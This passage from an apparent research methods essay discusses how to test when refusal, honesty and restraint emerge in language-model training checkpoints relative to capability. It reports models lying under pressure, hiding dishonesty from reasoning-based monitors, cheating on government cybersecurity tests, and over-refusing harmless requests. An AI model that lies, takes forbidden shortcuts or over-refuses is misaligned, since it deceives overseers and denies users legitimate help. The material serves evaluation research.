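The matching passages also showed that the word "thinks" biased OLMo 2 13B towards the original location, whether or not the character had seen the move. When the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the", the model averaged 67.5% over pretraining on passages where David was mistaken, but only 50.3% on those where he was right. When the sentence instead described David going to get the wine, the averages were 29.5% and 78.1%. A researcher who tested only false beliefs with the word "thinks" would have mistaken part of this bias for an understanding of other minds.

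The same approach would work for exploit code. Each item could describe one software flaw and come with three requests. In the first, the owner of a test machine asks for a working exploit, which measures capability. In the second, a stranger asks for the same exploit to use against a hospital, which measures refusal. The third asks whether an assistant should fulfil the hospital request, which measures judgement. If a model could write the exploit and recognise the hospital request as wrong, but helped anyway, its behaviour would lag behind its capability even though its understanding did not.

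### Refusal: harmful and harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is common enough to have its own tests. Paul Röttger and colleagues published one of the first, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a running Python process. The other 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts.

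Suppose three checkpoints from one training run gave these results:

| Checkpoint | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of training | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| 85% of training | 96% | 70% | 26 points |
| 95% of training | 96% | 4% | 92 points |

If the criterion is refusing 95% of harmful requests, the model meets it 85% of the way through training. If the model must also answer 95% of harmless requests, it meets the criterion 95% of the way through. At the 85% checkpoint, the model had learned to refuse but was still poor at telling the two kinds of request apart. The difference between the two refusal rates, shown in the last column, is a useful summary because a model that refuses at random scores about zero however often it refuses. Researchers should also report both rates, since a difference of 50 points could come from a dangerous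 model that refuses half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, or from a safe model that refuses all of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones.

The harmless requests need to be similar to the harmful ones in topic and wording. If the harmless requests are all about recipes and holiday plans, a model can score well just by reacting to words like "password" and "exploit". Pairs like the owner's and the intruder's account-recovery requests prevent this.

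Such pairs also test capability without additional prompts, provided the grader records whether the model refused, tried and failed, or tried and succeeded. A model that tries to help the owner but gives instructions that don't work has not over-refused, but it has not demonstrated the capability either. Early checkpoints need a fourth category for output that is neither a refusal nor an attempt, because a pure text predictor may continue the request with more questions.

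### Honesty: separating lies from mistakes

Many tests described as measuring honesty only check whether answers are true. Scores on such a test rise as a model learns more facts, so a study that used one as its safety test would compare one kind of knowledge with another.

The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues released in 2025, measures honesty separately from accuracy. The model first answers a factual question put in several neutral ways, which shows what it believes. It then has to address the same matter in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as speaking for a company with something to hide. If the second answer contradicts the first, the model has lied. Comparing the neutral answer with the facts gives the accuracy score. Both scores therefore come from the same items, which provides the matching a checkpoint study needs. Larger models were more accurate on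 MASK but no more honest.

One weakness of this method is that the neutral answer may not reflect what the model believes, and a model that speaks for a company may be playing a role set by its instructions. At early checkpoints, the neutral answers may also vary between attempts. Those items should be counted as missing, because the model has no settled view to contradict. Counting them as honest would inflate the honesty scores of checkpoints that lack the relevant knowledge.

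The amount of pressure also needs to be the same at every checkpoint. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) uses dilemmas in which the penalty for honesty can be adjusted. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models that had to recommend the honest or the dishonest option immediately favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and the probability of an honest answer tended to fall as the penalty grew. These dilemmas measure the advice a model gives, so they cannot replace a test that compares what the model says with what it holds to be true. But an adjustable penalty would be useful in other tests, because researchers could use it to find how much pressure a checkpoint can withstand.

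The study also found that models from several families became more honest when they reasoned before answering, and that longer reasoning generally helped more. Yuan and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, people tended to become less honest when they had time to deliberate. If a researcher lets each checkpoint reason through the coding test but demands an immediate answer on the honesty test, honesty will look less developed than it is.

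The tests need to check the model's final answer, because its reasoning doesn't reliably show when that answer will be dishonest. When another model tried to predict the final recommendation from the reasoning alone, it was right about 97% of the time if the recommendation was honest but only about 53% of the time if it was dishonest, which is close to guessing. Dishonest answers were also less stable, and often became honest when the researchers reworded the question or asked it again. A test that asks each question once will therefore give noisy results on the questions that draw dishonest answers, so it is better to use several wordings and average the results.

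### Restraint: making cheating worthwhile

A model with no reason to break a rule will usually keep it, so a restraint test needs tasks where cheating would help the model succeed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used such tasks in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model searches for a hidden piece of text within set limits. AISI defined cheating as any shortcut that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, each over 475 runs. At 475 runs, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, even if every run is independent, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. Two neighbouring checkpoints could easily differ by as little, and ranking them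 would take several thousand runs of each.

Raw rates of cheating also depend on whether the model is able to cheat, as SABER found with coding agents. One solution is to run each task twice, once with the shortcut allowed and once with it forbidden. Suppose an early checkpoint takes the shortcut in 10% of runs when it is allowed and 5% when it is forbidden, while a later checkpoint takes it in 80% and 20%. The raw rate of cheating has quadrupled, from 5% to 20%, but it has fallen from half the permitted rate to a quarter. The rule has more influence on the later checkpoint's behaviour, even though that checkpoint does more harm. Developers should use the raw rate when deciding whether to deploy a checkpoint, but the ratio of the two rates is more useful for studying how restraint develops.

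The task should also have a permitted route, and the difficulty of that route should vary. If the route is easy, the model has no reason to cheat. If it always fails, the model can only cheat or give up, and some models may cheat because they assume that the user wants the task finished even if that means breaking the rule. Testing an easy route, an impossible one and at least one in between shows how hard the permitted route has to be before a checkpoint breaks the rule.

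Finally, a model may break a rule because it has misunderstood it. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often said the actions were permitted, which AISI thought might sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. Asking afterwards is a poor way to find out, because a model that cheats may also lie about it. It is better to show the rule and the proposed action to a copy of the same checkpoint that has not attempted the task, and ask whether the rule allows the action. If the copy answers wrongly, it has misunderstood the rule, and researchers can score that task separately.

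### Is the safety test another capability test?

Even a carefully designed safety test may turn out to measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. As a general capability score, they used the single weighted combination of these scores that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

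Two benchmarks that developers used as evidence of alignment correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench looked like another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They treated correlations below 40% as low, but added that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

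These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and neither benchmark directly measures refusal, honesty or restraint. Later tests of specific behaviours gave different results. MASK found no gain in honesty with size, and CyberScoop summarised AISI's 2026 results as finding no relation between cheating and capability. AISI itself, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, is more cautious. It says that training techniques substantially shape cheating, "and not just raw capability", so capability may still play some part. AISI's tests could not rule that out anyway, because they covered only a handful of leading models, all highly capable.

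The check is still worth running before a checkpoint study, but on finished models from many developers, because almost every score rises within a single training run and even unrelated skills will be strongly correlated. If a proposed refusal test ranks finished models in nearly the same order as a coding test does, more capable models may really be better at refusing, perhaps because their developers also spend more on safety. Alternatively, the refusal test may mostly measure how well a model understands complicated requests. Testing comprehension of the same requests separately would help to decide between these explanations. If comprehension accounts for the ranking, any lag between the refusal and coding tests may only reflect a difference in difficulty, like the 40-point lag between two tests of the same ability.

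## Choosing the checkpoints and getting each one to show what it can do

Matched tests can still show a false lag if the models differ in more than how far they have been trained, or if an early checkpoint has learned something the test does not bring out. Psychologists face similar problems when they study the effects of age.

### Comparing models or following one

A cross-sectional study compares people of different ages, usually testing each person once. It is quick, but a fifteen-year-old and a forty-year-old also differ in schooling, health and the technology they grew up with. A longitudinal study tests the same people as they grow older, which removes most of these differences but takes years.

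Comparisons between released models are cross-sectional, and two models from the same developer can differ in architecture, data and post-training. If the newer one is better at both coding and refusing, it may refuse better only because the developer spent more on safety that year. Checkpoints from a single run allow a longitudinal comparison, because they share an architecture and starting weights, and each one has been through all the training that produced the earlier ones.

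The two designs can give opposite answers. McCormick, Qu and Telzer (2017), in *Activation in Context*, scanned 20 adolescents at 14 and again at 15 while they pressed a button for every letter except X. Those whose activity in part of the prefrontal cortex built up more over the session at 14 tended to report less risk-taking a year later, after adjusting for what they had reported at 14. But those whose build-up grew between the two scans tended to report more. A researcher with only the first scan would have concluded that this activity protects adolescents from taking risks.

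Arithmetic may explain part of the reversal. The change is the second measurement minus the first, so anything associated with a low first measurement will tend to be associated with a large rise. McCormick and colleagues therefore looked at the second scan alone and again found that more activity was associated with more risk-taking, but the cluster was too small to pass their usual statistical correction. The same problem arises when researchers relate a model's gain in refusal to its starting score, so reporting the score at every checkpoint as well as the gains is safer.

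### One run is one individual

A longitudinal study can still mislead if it reports only the average. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *The Developmental Mismatch in Structural Brain Maturation during Adolescence*, avoided this by following each participant through at least three scans. Most showed the predicted mismatch, with the amygdala, the reward region or both maturing before the prefrontal cortex. Pfeifer and Allen pointed out, however, that the split for the reward region alone was nearly even. The researchers also asked 24 participants about the risks they had taken as teenagers, and found no relationship between their answers and the mismatch. The sample was small and the answers relied on memory, so the study could have missed a modest relationship, but it does not support the idea that the mismatch explains an individual's behaviour.

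Training runs can differ in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a model ten times. In six runs, refusal appears later than the ability to write exploits by 30% of the training run, and in the other four it appears earlier by 10%. The average lag is 14% of the run, although no run has that lag and four have none. Researchers should calculate the lag for each run before averaging.

Most studies have only one run, and adding prompts does not make up for that. If lags vary between runs with a standard deviation *σ*, and the test adds measurement noise with a standard deviation *τ* in each run, the standard error of the average lag over *R* runs is

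√((*σ*² + *τ*²) / *R*)

More prompts reduce *τ* but not *σ*. Suppose *σ* is 6 points and a test with 1,000 prompts has a *τ* of 4. One run then gives a standard error of 7.2 points. Using 100,000 prompts reduces it only to 6.0, whereas four runs with 1,000 fresh prompts each reduce it to 3.6. A single run can show that this model had a lag, but it provides little evidence about whether the same recipe would produce one again.

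#### What repeated runs show

Researchers can repeat a training run with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It found that pretraining was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

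Stable averages can hide large differences in particular behaviours. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter model for social stereotypes. On one benchmark, the final overall scores were within 3.94 percentage points of one another, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. Narrow categories usually have fewer test items, which may explain some of the wider spread. The ranking of the seeds also changed during training, so a run that looks unusual at one checkpoint may look ordinary at the next.

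The PolyPythias runs stop at the end of pretraining, so they can't be used to measure how much the point at which refusal appears varies between runs. Repeating only the post-training, starting several times from the same pretrained checkpoint, takes less compute. This captures the variation from post-training but not from pretraining, and the results of even brief fine-tuning can vary a lot. In one part, *Represented but misread* trained a model on random labels, with three seeds, to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. Depending on the seed, the model leaned towards answering "AI" or leaned strongly towards "human".

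### Giving each checkpoint the same opportunity

A meta-analysis of 28 studies by Defoe and colleagues, part of *The Puzzle of Adolescent Risk Taking* (Defoe, 2016), showed that adolescents take no more risks than children in the laboratory, although surveys find that they do in everyday life. A later review that builds on it, *Heightened adolescent risk-taking?*, adds that adolescents took fewer risks than children when a task let them opt out. It attributes the difference between the laboratory and everyday life partly to exposure to risk. Children may be just as reckless as adolescents but have fewer opportunities to take risks, such as by driving.

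Models also differ in their opportunities to misbehave. A finished model with internet access may cause more incidents than an early checkpoint with no outside access, even if both are equally inclined to break rules. Every checkpoint should therefore get the same tools, permissions and number of steps. Even then, an early checkpoint may lose track of a long task before it reaches the point where cheating would help. Some checkpoints cannot take in a long task at all. OLMo 2 7B, for instance, can read only 4,096 tokens at once.

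One solution is to start every checkpoint from the same half-finished task. The researcher writes a short record of the work so far, ending just after the permitted method has failed, and lets each checkpoint choose the next action. This tests whether a checkpoint turns to a forbidden method at that point, even if it could not have got there by itself. It does not show how often the checkpoint would get there in real use, so developers also need to test whole tasks.

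### Which models have public checkpoints

Few model families have public checkpoints from both pretraining and post-training, and each has gaps that matter for a study of safety.

| Family | Pretraining checkpoints | Post-training checkpoints | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Step 0 to step 143,000, in many sizes | None | No stage that teaches refusal |
| PolyPythias | Ten seeds at each of five sizes | None | Small models without refusal training |
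| OLMo 2 | Yes, including mid-training | SFT, DPO and RL | Few early checkpoints in the main 1B run |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yes, including mid-training | SFT, DPO and RL in two lines, and RL alone in a third | All three lines share one pretraining run |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Finished base model | SFT, RL, DPO and final alignment | Nothing between the ends of stages |
| SmolLM2 | Yes | Finished chat models | At most 1.7 billion parameters |

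OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are the best choices for timing a safety behaviour because they cover the whole training sequence. Their end-of-stage checkpoints can show, for example, that refusal appeared during SFT, but not whether it took a hundred updates or ten thousand. To find out, researchers have to rerun the stage and save checkpoints more often, as the study that resumed OLMo 2 1B did.

All these models are also much weaker than the leading commercial ones. Many of their checkpoints may never write a working exploit, in which case researchers can't compare when that skill appears with when refusal appears. They can use easier skills instead, but a lag between simple coding and refusal may not hold for dangerous skills in larger models. The developers of the leading models could test this directly, since they have the checkpoints.

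### How to space the checkpoints

It is better to choose checkpoints separately within each training stage, including the first and last of every stage, than to space them evenly across the whole run. On the Olmo 3 schedule, 5% of the training tokens is about 300 billion, three times the length of mid-training, so a researcher who tested a checkpoint every 5% could skip mid-training and SFT entirely.

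Checkpoints also need to be closer together where behaviour changes quickly. Yahia and colleagues tested the first 20 available checkpoints and then sampled every 5% within each stage. The main run of OLMo 2 1B had only six checkpoints before step 30,000, so they added a separate early run from the same starting weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The Pythia developers planned for this by saving checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and every 1,000 steps after that. Refusal probably changes fastest at the start of SFT, so a similar doubling pattern should begin again there.

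Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is an unreliable guide to when a model changes during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), the loss of OLMo 2 and Pythia models fell fairly steadily while their internal representations went through three phases. In a short early phase, the representations contracted into a few dimensions and the models produced repetitive text. The representations then spread out, and later concentrated again. Pythia's accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose mainly in the last phase.

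The study can save computing time by testing widely spaced checkpoints first, then testing more checkpoints around the point where a score crosses its criterion. However, this can miss a score that rises and falls between two of the widely spaced checkpoints, so the study should also test a few randomly chosen checkpoints in the intervals where no crossing appeared.

### Learning rates and merged checkpoints

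The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually keep it high for much of training and lower it towards the end. A checkpoint saved while the rate is high can score below what the model has learned, because each update is based on a small sample of text and so pushes the weights partly in random directions.

A model with one weight, *w*, shows why. Suppose the best value of *w* is 0, and the loss rises on either side as ½*hw*², where *h* is the curvature. If the gradient at each update has random noise with variance *σ*², and the learning rate *η* is small and constant, *w* keeps moving around 0 without settling there. The average extra loss is approximately

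*ησ*² / 4

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore cuts the extra loss to about a tenth, even though the best value of *w* has not changed. Real models have billions of weights that interact, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) gives some evidence of this settling in OLMo 2 1B. It measured how the model's internal representations grouped word meanings at different points in mid-training, as the learning rate fell steadily to zero. The groupings varied between checkpoints while the rate was high and converged as it fell. This shows that the representations became more stable, but not how much test scores improved. Mid-training also used new data, which may have contributed to the convergence.

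The effect can distort the measured lag. Suppose a model has learned enough to write exploits by the middle of pretraining, but the high learning rate keeps its score just below the criterion until mid-training. The capability then appears to arrive later than it did. Refusal training usually comes afterwards, at a low learning rate, so the measured date for refusal is less affected and the lag looks too short.

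To correct for this, researchers can make a side branch from each checkpoint. They continue training on the same mixture of data while lowering the learning rate to zero, then test the resulting model. The branches should be short and equally long, because they add a little training. This method takes extra computing, and it works best if the developer has released the optimiser's state.

#### Merged checkpoints

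Developers sometimes average the weights of several models. Ashoff and Rodu describe how the Allen Institute ran mid-training for OLMo 2 1B three times and averaged the results to make the final base model. Averaging cancels some of the random movement in the weights and often improves scores. But no training step produced the averaged model, so a jump in the score at that point comes from the averaging. The three runs also happened in parallel, so a graph that places them end to end makes mid-training look three times as long as it was.

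Researchers can also easily join checkpoints from different branches into one curve by mistake. When Yahia and colleagues compared OLMo 2 1B before and after post-training, they used the last mid-training checkpoint as the starting model instead of the released base model, because post-training had started from that checkpoint. A curve from the released base model into SFT would have joined two branches. Researchers should trace the parent of every checkpoint, follow one branch from start to finish, and plot any merged model as a separate point.

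### Getting an early checkpoint to answer

A model that has only been pretrained may continue a harmful request with more requests, which is neither refusal nor compliance. It would probably also fail to answer a harmless request in the same chat format. During SFT the model learns how to answer in a chat, so refusal and coding scores may both jump. If the refusal test depends on the chat format more than the coding test does, refusal will seem to develop later than coding ability.

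Elicitation is the prompting or brief training that researchers use to get a model to show what it can do. Four methods are common, and each can change when a behaviour appears.

#### Examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the question, so a text predictor can continue the pattern. It needs no extra training, but later checkpoints are usually better at following patterns, so the method may help them more. Very early checkpoints may not benefit at all. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 and Pythia checkpoints from before mid-training often gave no valid answer even after five examples.

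The number and order of examples also matter. In *Represented but misread*, models judged whether a human or an AI had written short German chat messages. Two labelled examples hardly helped, but 16 reliably improved the results in 8 of 11 conditions. The label of the last example could influence the answer, so the study alternated it between sets of examples.

Examples can also bias refusal tests. Examples of refusals make the model more likely to refuse, while examples with only helpful answers make it more likely to comply. A reasonable compromise is to use equal numbers of both, on topics unrelated to the test, and to keep the examples the same at every checkpoint. The score then measures whether the model refuses the right requests after seeing examples of refusals, which is easier than refusing without them.

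#### Answer probabilities

Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to different answers instead of having it write one. This works from the first checkpoint and reveals gradual changes that written answers would hide. But knowing which of two answers is more likely may tell researchers little about what the model would write. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.02% to opening with a refusal and 0.01% to opening with an offer of help. A refusal is twice as likely as an offer of help, but the model would open with something else more than 99.9% of the time.

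One-word answers make this easier to check. *Represented but misread* recorded the total probability of the two permitted words and excluded conditions where it was below 30% from its main comparisons. It also asked each question with the options in both orders. When judging the chat messages, the OLMo 2 base model preferred "AI" for 89% of texts with one order and for none with the other. Using only one order could have made this effect look like a strong judgement about the texts.

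#### Internal probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, for example to tell true statements from false ones. It can find information that the model's answers do not reflect. *Represented but misread* shows this most clearly in a test with negated statements, such as one saying that an Indian city is not in China. The study's scores convert to the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a false one, where guessing gives 50%.

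| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | about 71% | about 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 100% | about 27% | about 100% |

Both base models contained the information, but OLMo 2 made little use of it and Apertus tended to rank the statements backwards. After SFT, both answered almost perfectly. A researcher would therefore date this ability to SFT based on the models' answers, but to pretraining or mid-training based on probes. The dates differ because a model can hold information before it uses it. This gap doesn't appear in every model, since the base models of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already answered perfectly.

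SFT changed how OLMo 2 processed the statement as well as its final answer, even though the probe results might suggest that only the answer changed. Copying only the fine-tuned model's internal activity for the words of the statement into the base model, at layer 12 of 32, transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same procedure transferred at most 23%.

Probes can also overstate what a model has learned, because the probe does some of the learning itself. In the authorship test, a classifier that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better. A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests might likewise be reacting to words such as "hospital". Researchers should compare it with a word-frequency classifier and try it on requests with different wording. Even a good probe would show only that a model had information it could use to refuse. That is relevant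 to whether judgement develops before behaviour, but researchers would still need to test whether the model refuses.

#### Brief fine-tuning

The last method gives every checkpoint the same short training before the test. This removes most problems with format, but it may teach the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. *Represented but misread* fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in one condition added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of who had written a news text. On new news texts, the chance of ranking an AI text as more AI-like than a human one rose from about 42% without the judgements to almost 100% with them. On the chat messages, it fell from about 51% to 34%, because the signs of AI writing in news did not distinguish AI from human texts in the same way there.

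In two control conditions, models practised either with random labels or on an unrelated judgement in the same layout. Both groups stayed close to chance on the news texts, so the result depended on the correct labels rather than on practice at answering. In the same way, a small set of refusal examples could make an early checkpoint appear already able to refuse.

For a refusal test, the fine-tuning data should teach the chat format through harmless tasks and contain no refusals, so that any refusal that appears probably comes from earlier training. However, the same data could weaken refusal in a checkpoint that has already had safety training, so researchers should also test those checkpoints without the fine-tuning. They can also vary the amount of refusal training. If an early checkpoint needs 2,000 examples to reach the refusal criterion and a later one needs 50, the later checkpoint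 was much closer to refusing, even if neither refused beforehand.

#### Using the same effort for both tests

Testing capability and safety with different methods can create a lag in the results. Researchers often try hard to find the most a model can do, but test its safety with a single ordinary prompt. Suppose exploit-writing first appears at 60% of training when tested without fine-tuning and at 40% with it, while refusal, tested without fine-tuning, first appears at 85%. Comparing the 40% and 85% figures gives a lag of 45 percentage points, 20 of which come from the fine-tuning.

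The number of attempts has a similar effect. Coding tests often use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *N* recorded attempts were successful, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A checkpoint that succeeds in 10 of 512 attempts has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@64 of about 74%. The choice of *k* also affects comparisons between stages, because RL can make a model's answers less varied, as Li and colleagues found. Its first attempt may then improve much more than its best of 64.

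Researchers making a decision about risk are right to look for the strongest capability, since an attacker can try 64 times and needs only one working exploit. The matching safety test should therefore measure whether the checkpoint refuses all 64 times. To determine which behaviour develops first, researchers should use the same elicitation method for both tests at every checkpoint. If the order changes when they switch from few-shot prompts to brief fine-tuning, they have not yet established which came first.

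## Putting capability and safety on one scale

Even when both tests use the same elicitation, their scores are in different units. A mathematics score depends on how hard the problems are, and a refusal rate depends on which harmful requests the researchers chose and how they worded them. The scores a model can get without any skill also differ, since guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, while refusing everything earns 100% on a set of harmful requests. Scoring 80% on both tests therefore doesn't mean that a model is equally good at mathematics and refusal, and the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how far one lags behind the other.

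The lag formulas avoid this problem by subtracting dates instead of scores. But claiming that safety grows more slowly than capability, or that the gap between them is widening, still requires comparing the sizes of two gains. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that the result of such a comparison can depend entirely on the scale used.

### Interactions that disappear

In statistics, two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The claim that training improved capability more than refusal describes an interaction between the amount of training and the kind of test.

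*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) used an imaginary memory experiment to show how fragile these results are. People try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions, and the recall rate falls further in one condition than in the other. This doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition, because forgetting is a loss of information from memory, which nobody observes directly, and the recall rate may not rise in a straight line with the quality of that information. Loftus drew four possible relationships between the two, in all of which better information meant better recall, and applied each to the same recall rates. Under two of them, forgetting was faster in the condition where recall fell further. Under another, it was equally fast in both, and under the last it was faster in the other condition.

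He concluded that if we know only that the score rises with the underlying quantity, we can safely interpret only one kind of interaction, the crossover, in which one factor reverses the direction of the other's effect. Any other interaction can disappear under some change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order but changes the distances between them.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two increases are equal in kilometres per hour but unequal in minutes saved, and both descriptions are correct.

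They call an interaction removable if a change of scale can make it disappear, and they found that few psychologists knew about the problem. None of the 14 popular statistics textbooks they checked mentioned it. When they showed 100 students and academics a removable interaction, only four identified it as one. They also classified all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 issues of *Psychology and Aging*, some by eye because the articles gave too few details. Only four were clear crossovers. The rest were removable or borderline, where borderline means one of the effects appears to be exactly zero.

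The borderline type is common in training runs. For example, a model's coding may improve throughout pretraining while its refusal rate stays at 0%. The constant refusal rate may be a floor effect, so it is weak evidence that refusal wasn't developing.

### A gain that reverses

Suppose capability rises from 50% to 70% between two checkpoints, while refusal rises from 90% to 97%. In percentage points, capability gained 20 and refusal only 7, so safety seems to be growing more slowly.

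Now express the same results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Capability rises from ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Refusal rises from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48, a gain of 1.28, so safety now seems to be growing faster.

The log-odds scale stretches the distances near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points can be a large proportional change. Refusal failures fell from 10 in a hundred to 3, a cut of 70%, while capability failures fell from 50 in a hundred to 30, a cut of 40%. Other standard scales divide on the question:

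| Scale | Capability gain | Refusal gain | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 7 | Capability |
| Arcsine, 2 arcsin √*p* | 0.41 | 0.30 | Capability |
| Probit (position on a normal curve) | 0.52 | 0.60 | Refusal |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 1.28 | Refusal |
| Share of failures removed | 40% | 70% | Refusal |

Statisticians have good reasons for using each of these. The arcsine scale, for instance, makes random error roughly equal at every level of *p*. But that gives no reason to think that equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of learning. Wagenmakers and colleagues make the same point about log-odds, which they do not regard as a privileged scale.

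A developer can still use the observed scores directly. If an attacker sends 1,000 requests like those in the test, the earlier checkpoint will comply with about 100 and the later one with about 30. But it is harder to justify concluding that the model is learning to refuse more slowly than it is learning to code.

#### When the data allow more

Partial knowledge of the scale can help us compare gains. Loftus showed that if a score is known to flatten as the underlying quantity grows, a gain near the top represents more growth than an equal gain lower down. So if refusal went from 80% to 95% while capability went from 50% to 60%, and both scores flattened in the same way, refusal grew more on the underlying scale too. In the original example, the smaller gain is nearer the top, so this argument cannot show which gain represents more growth.

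Designs with at least three levels of each factor allow another check, which measurement theorists call double cancellation. It suits questions about a single test, such as whether pressure affects honesty less as training goes on. These figures come from one of Loftus's examples, with new labels:

| Checkpoint | High pressure | Moderate pressure | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 35% | 55% |
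| Middle | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Late | 50% | 70% | 90% |

There is no crossover here, because later checkpoints score higher at every level of pressure and less pressure raises the score at every checkpoint. Suppose an order-preserving change of scale could make each score the sum of a checkpoint effect and a pressure effect. The late checkpoint under moderate pressure (70%) beats the middle one under low pressure (65%), so late + moderate > middle + low. The middle checkpoint under high pressure (45%) beats the early one under moderate pressure (35%), so middle + high > early + moderate. Adding these inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives late + high > early + low. But the late checkpoint scores 50% under high pressure, which is lower than the early one's 55% under low pressure. The effect of pressure therefore differs between checkpoints, and no order-preserving change of scale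 can remove this interaction.

### Scoring by the step or by the episode

Scoring can also change the scale, even if no one transforms the data. Coding tests often score one short task at a time, whereas a restraint test may follow an agent through a long episode and fail it for a single forbidden action. Suppose that at each checkpoint the model is as likely to write a correct step as to stay within the rules at that step. If an episode has ten independent steps, the chance of completing it with no forbidden action is the per-step chance raised to the tenth power.

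| Checkpoint | Capability, per step | Restraint, per step | Restraint, per ten-step episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Late | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If the criterion for both tests is 0.90, the model passes the capability test at the early checkpoint but passes the restraint test only at the late one. The scoring causes the whole lag, because an episode score of 0.90 requires a per-step reliability of about 0.99.

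Taking the tenth root of a ten-step episode score recovers the per-step score only if the steps are independent. A model that breaks rules may do so repeatedly in the same few episodes. If it broke the rules at every step of 10% of episodes and at no step of the others, it would score 0.90 both per step and per episode. If it broke them exactly once in every episode, it would still score 0.90 per step but zero per episode. Researchers should therefore record each step and score both tests by the step, or require ten correct coding steps in a row to match the restraint test. They should also count only the steps at which breaking a rule would help, because an episode with one such step tests restraint only once.

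### The argument over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was at the centre of a dispute about language models in 2023. Researchers had reported emergent abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produced many of these jumps. If an answer contains *L* tokens and all of them must be right, then

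accuracy ≈ (chance of getting one token right)^*L*

The chance of getting a single token right can rise smoothly while accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is false, but its predictions fitted the results well. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, performance improved gradually instead of jumping. Adding more test questions also showed that small models, which had seemed unable to do the sums, were slightly better than chance. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match to the right answer, and the other gave full credit if the model assigned the highest probability to the right option and none otherwise.

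A follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), traced how multiple-choice scoring loses information. The log-probability of the correct answer was closely related to the computing power used in training. The relationship weakened when the researchers compared that answer only with the other options, and again when they scored the answer as right or wrong.

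#### Replies and later findings

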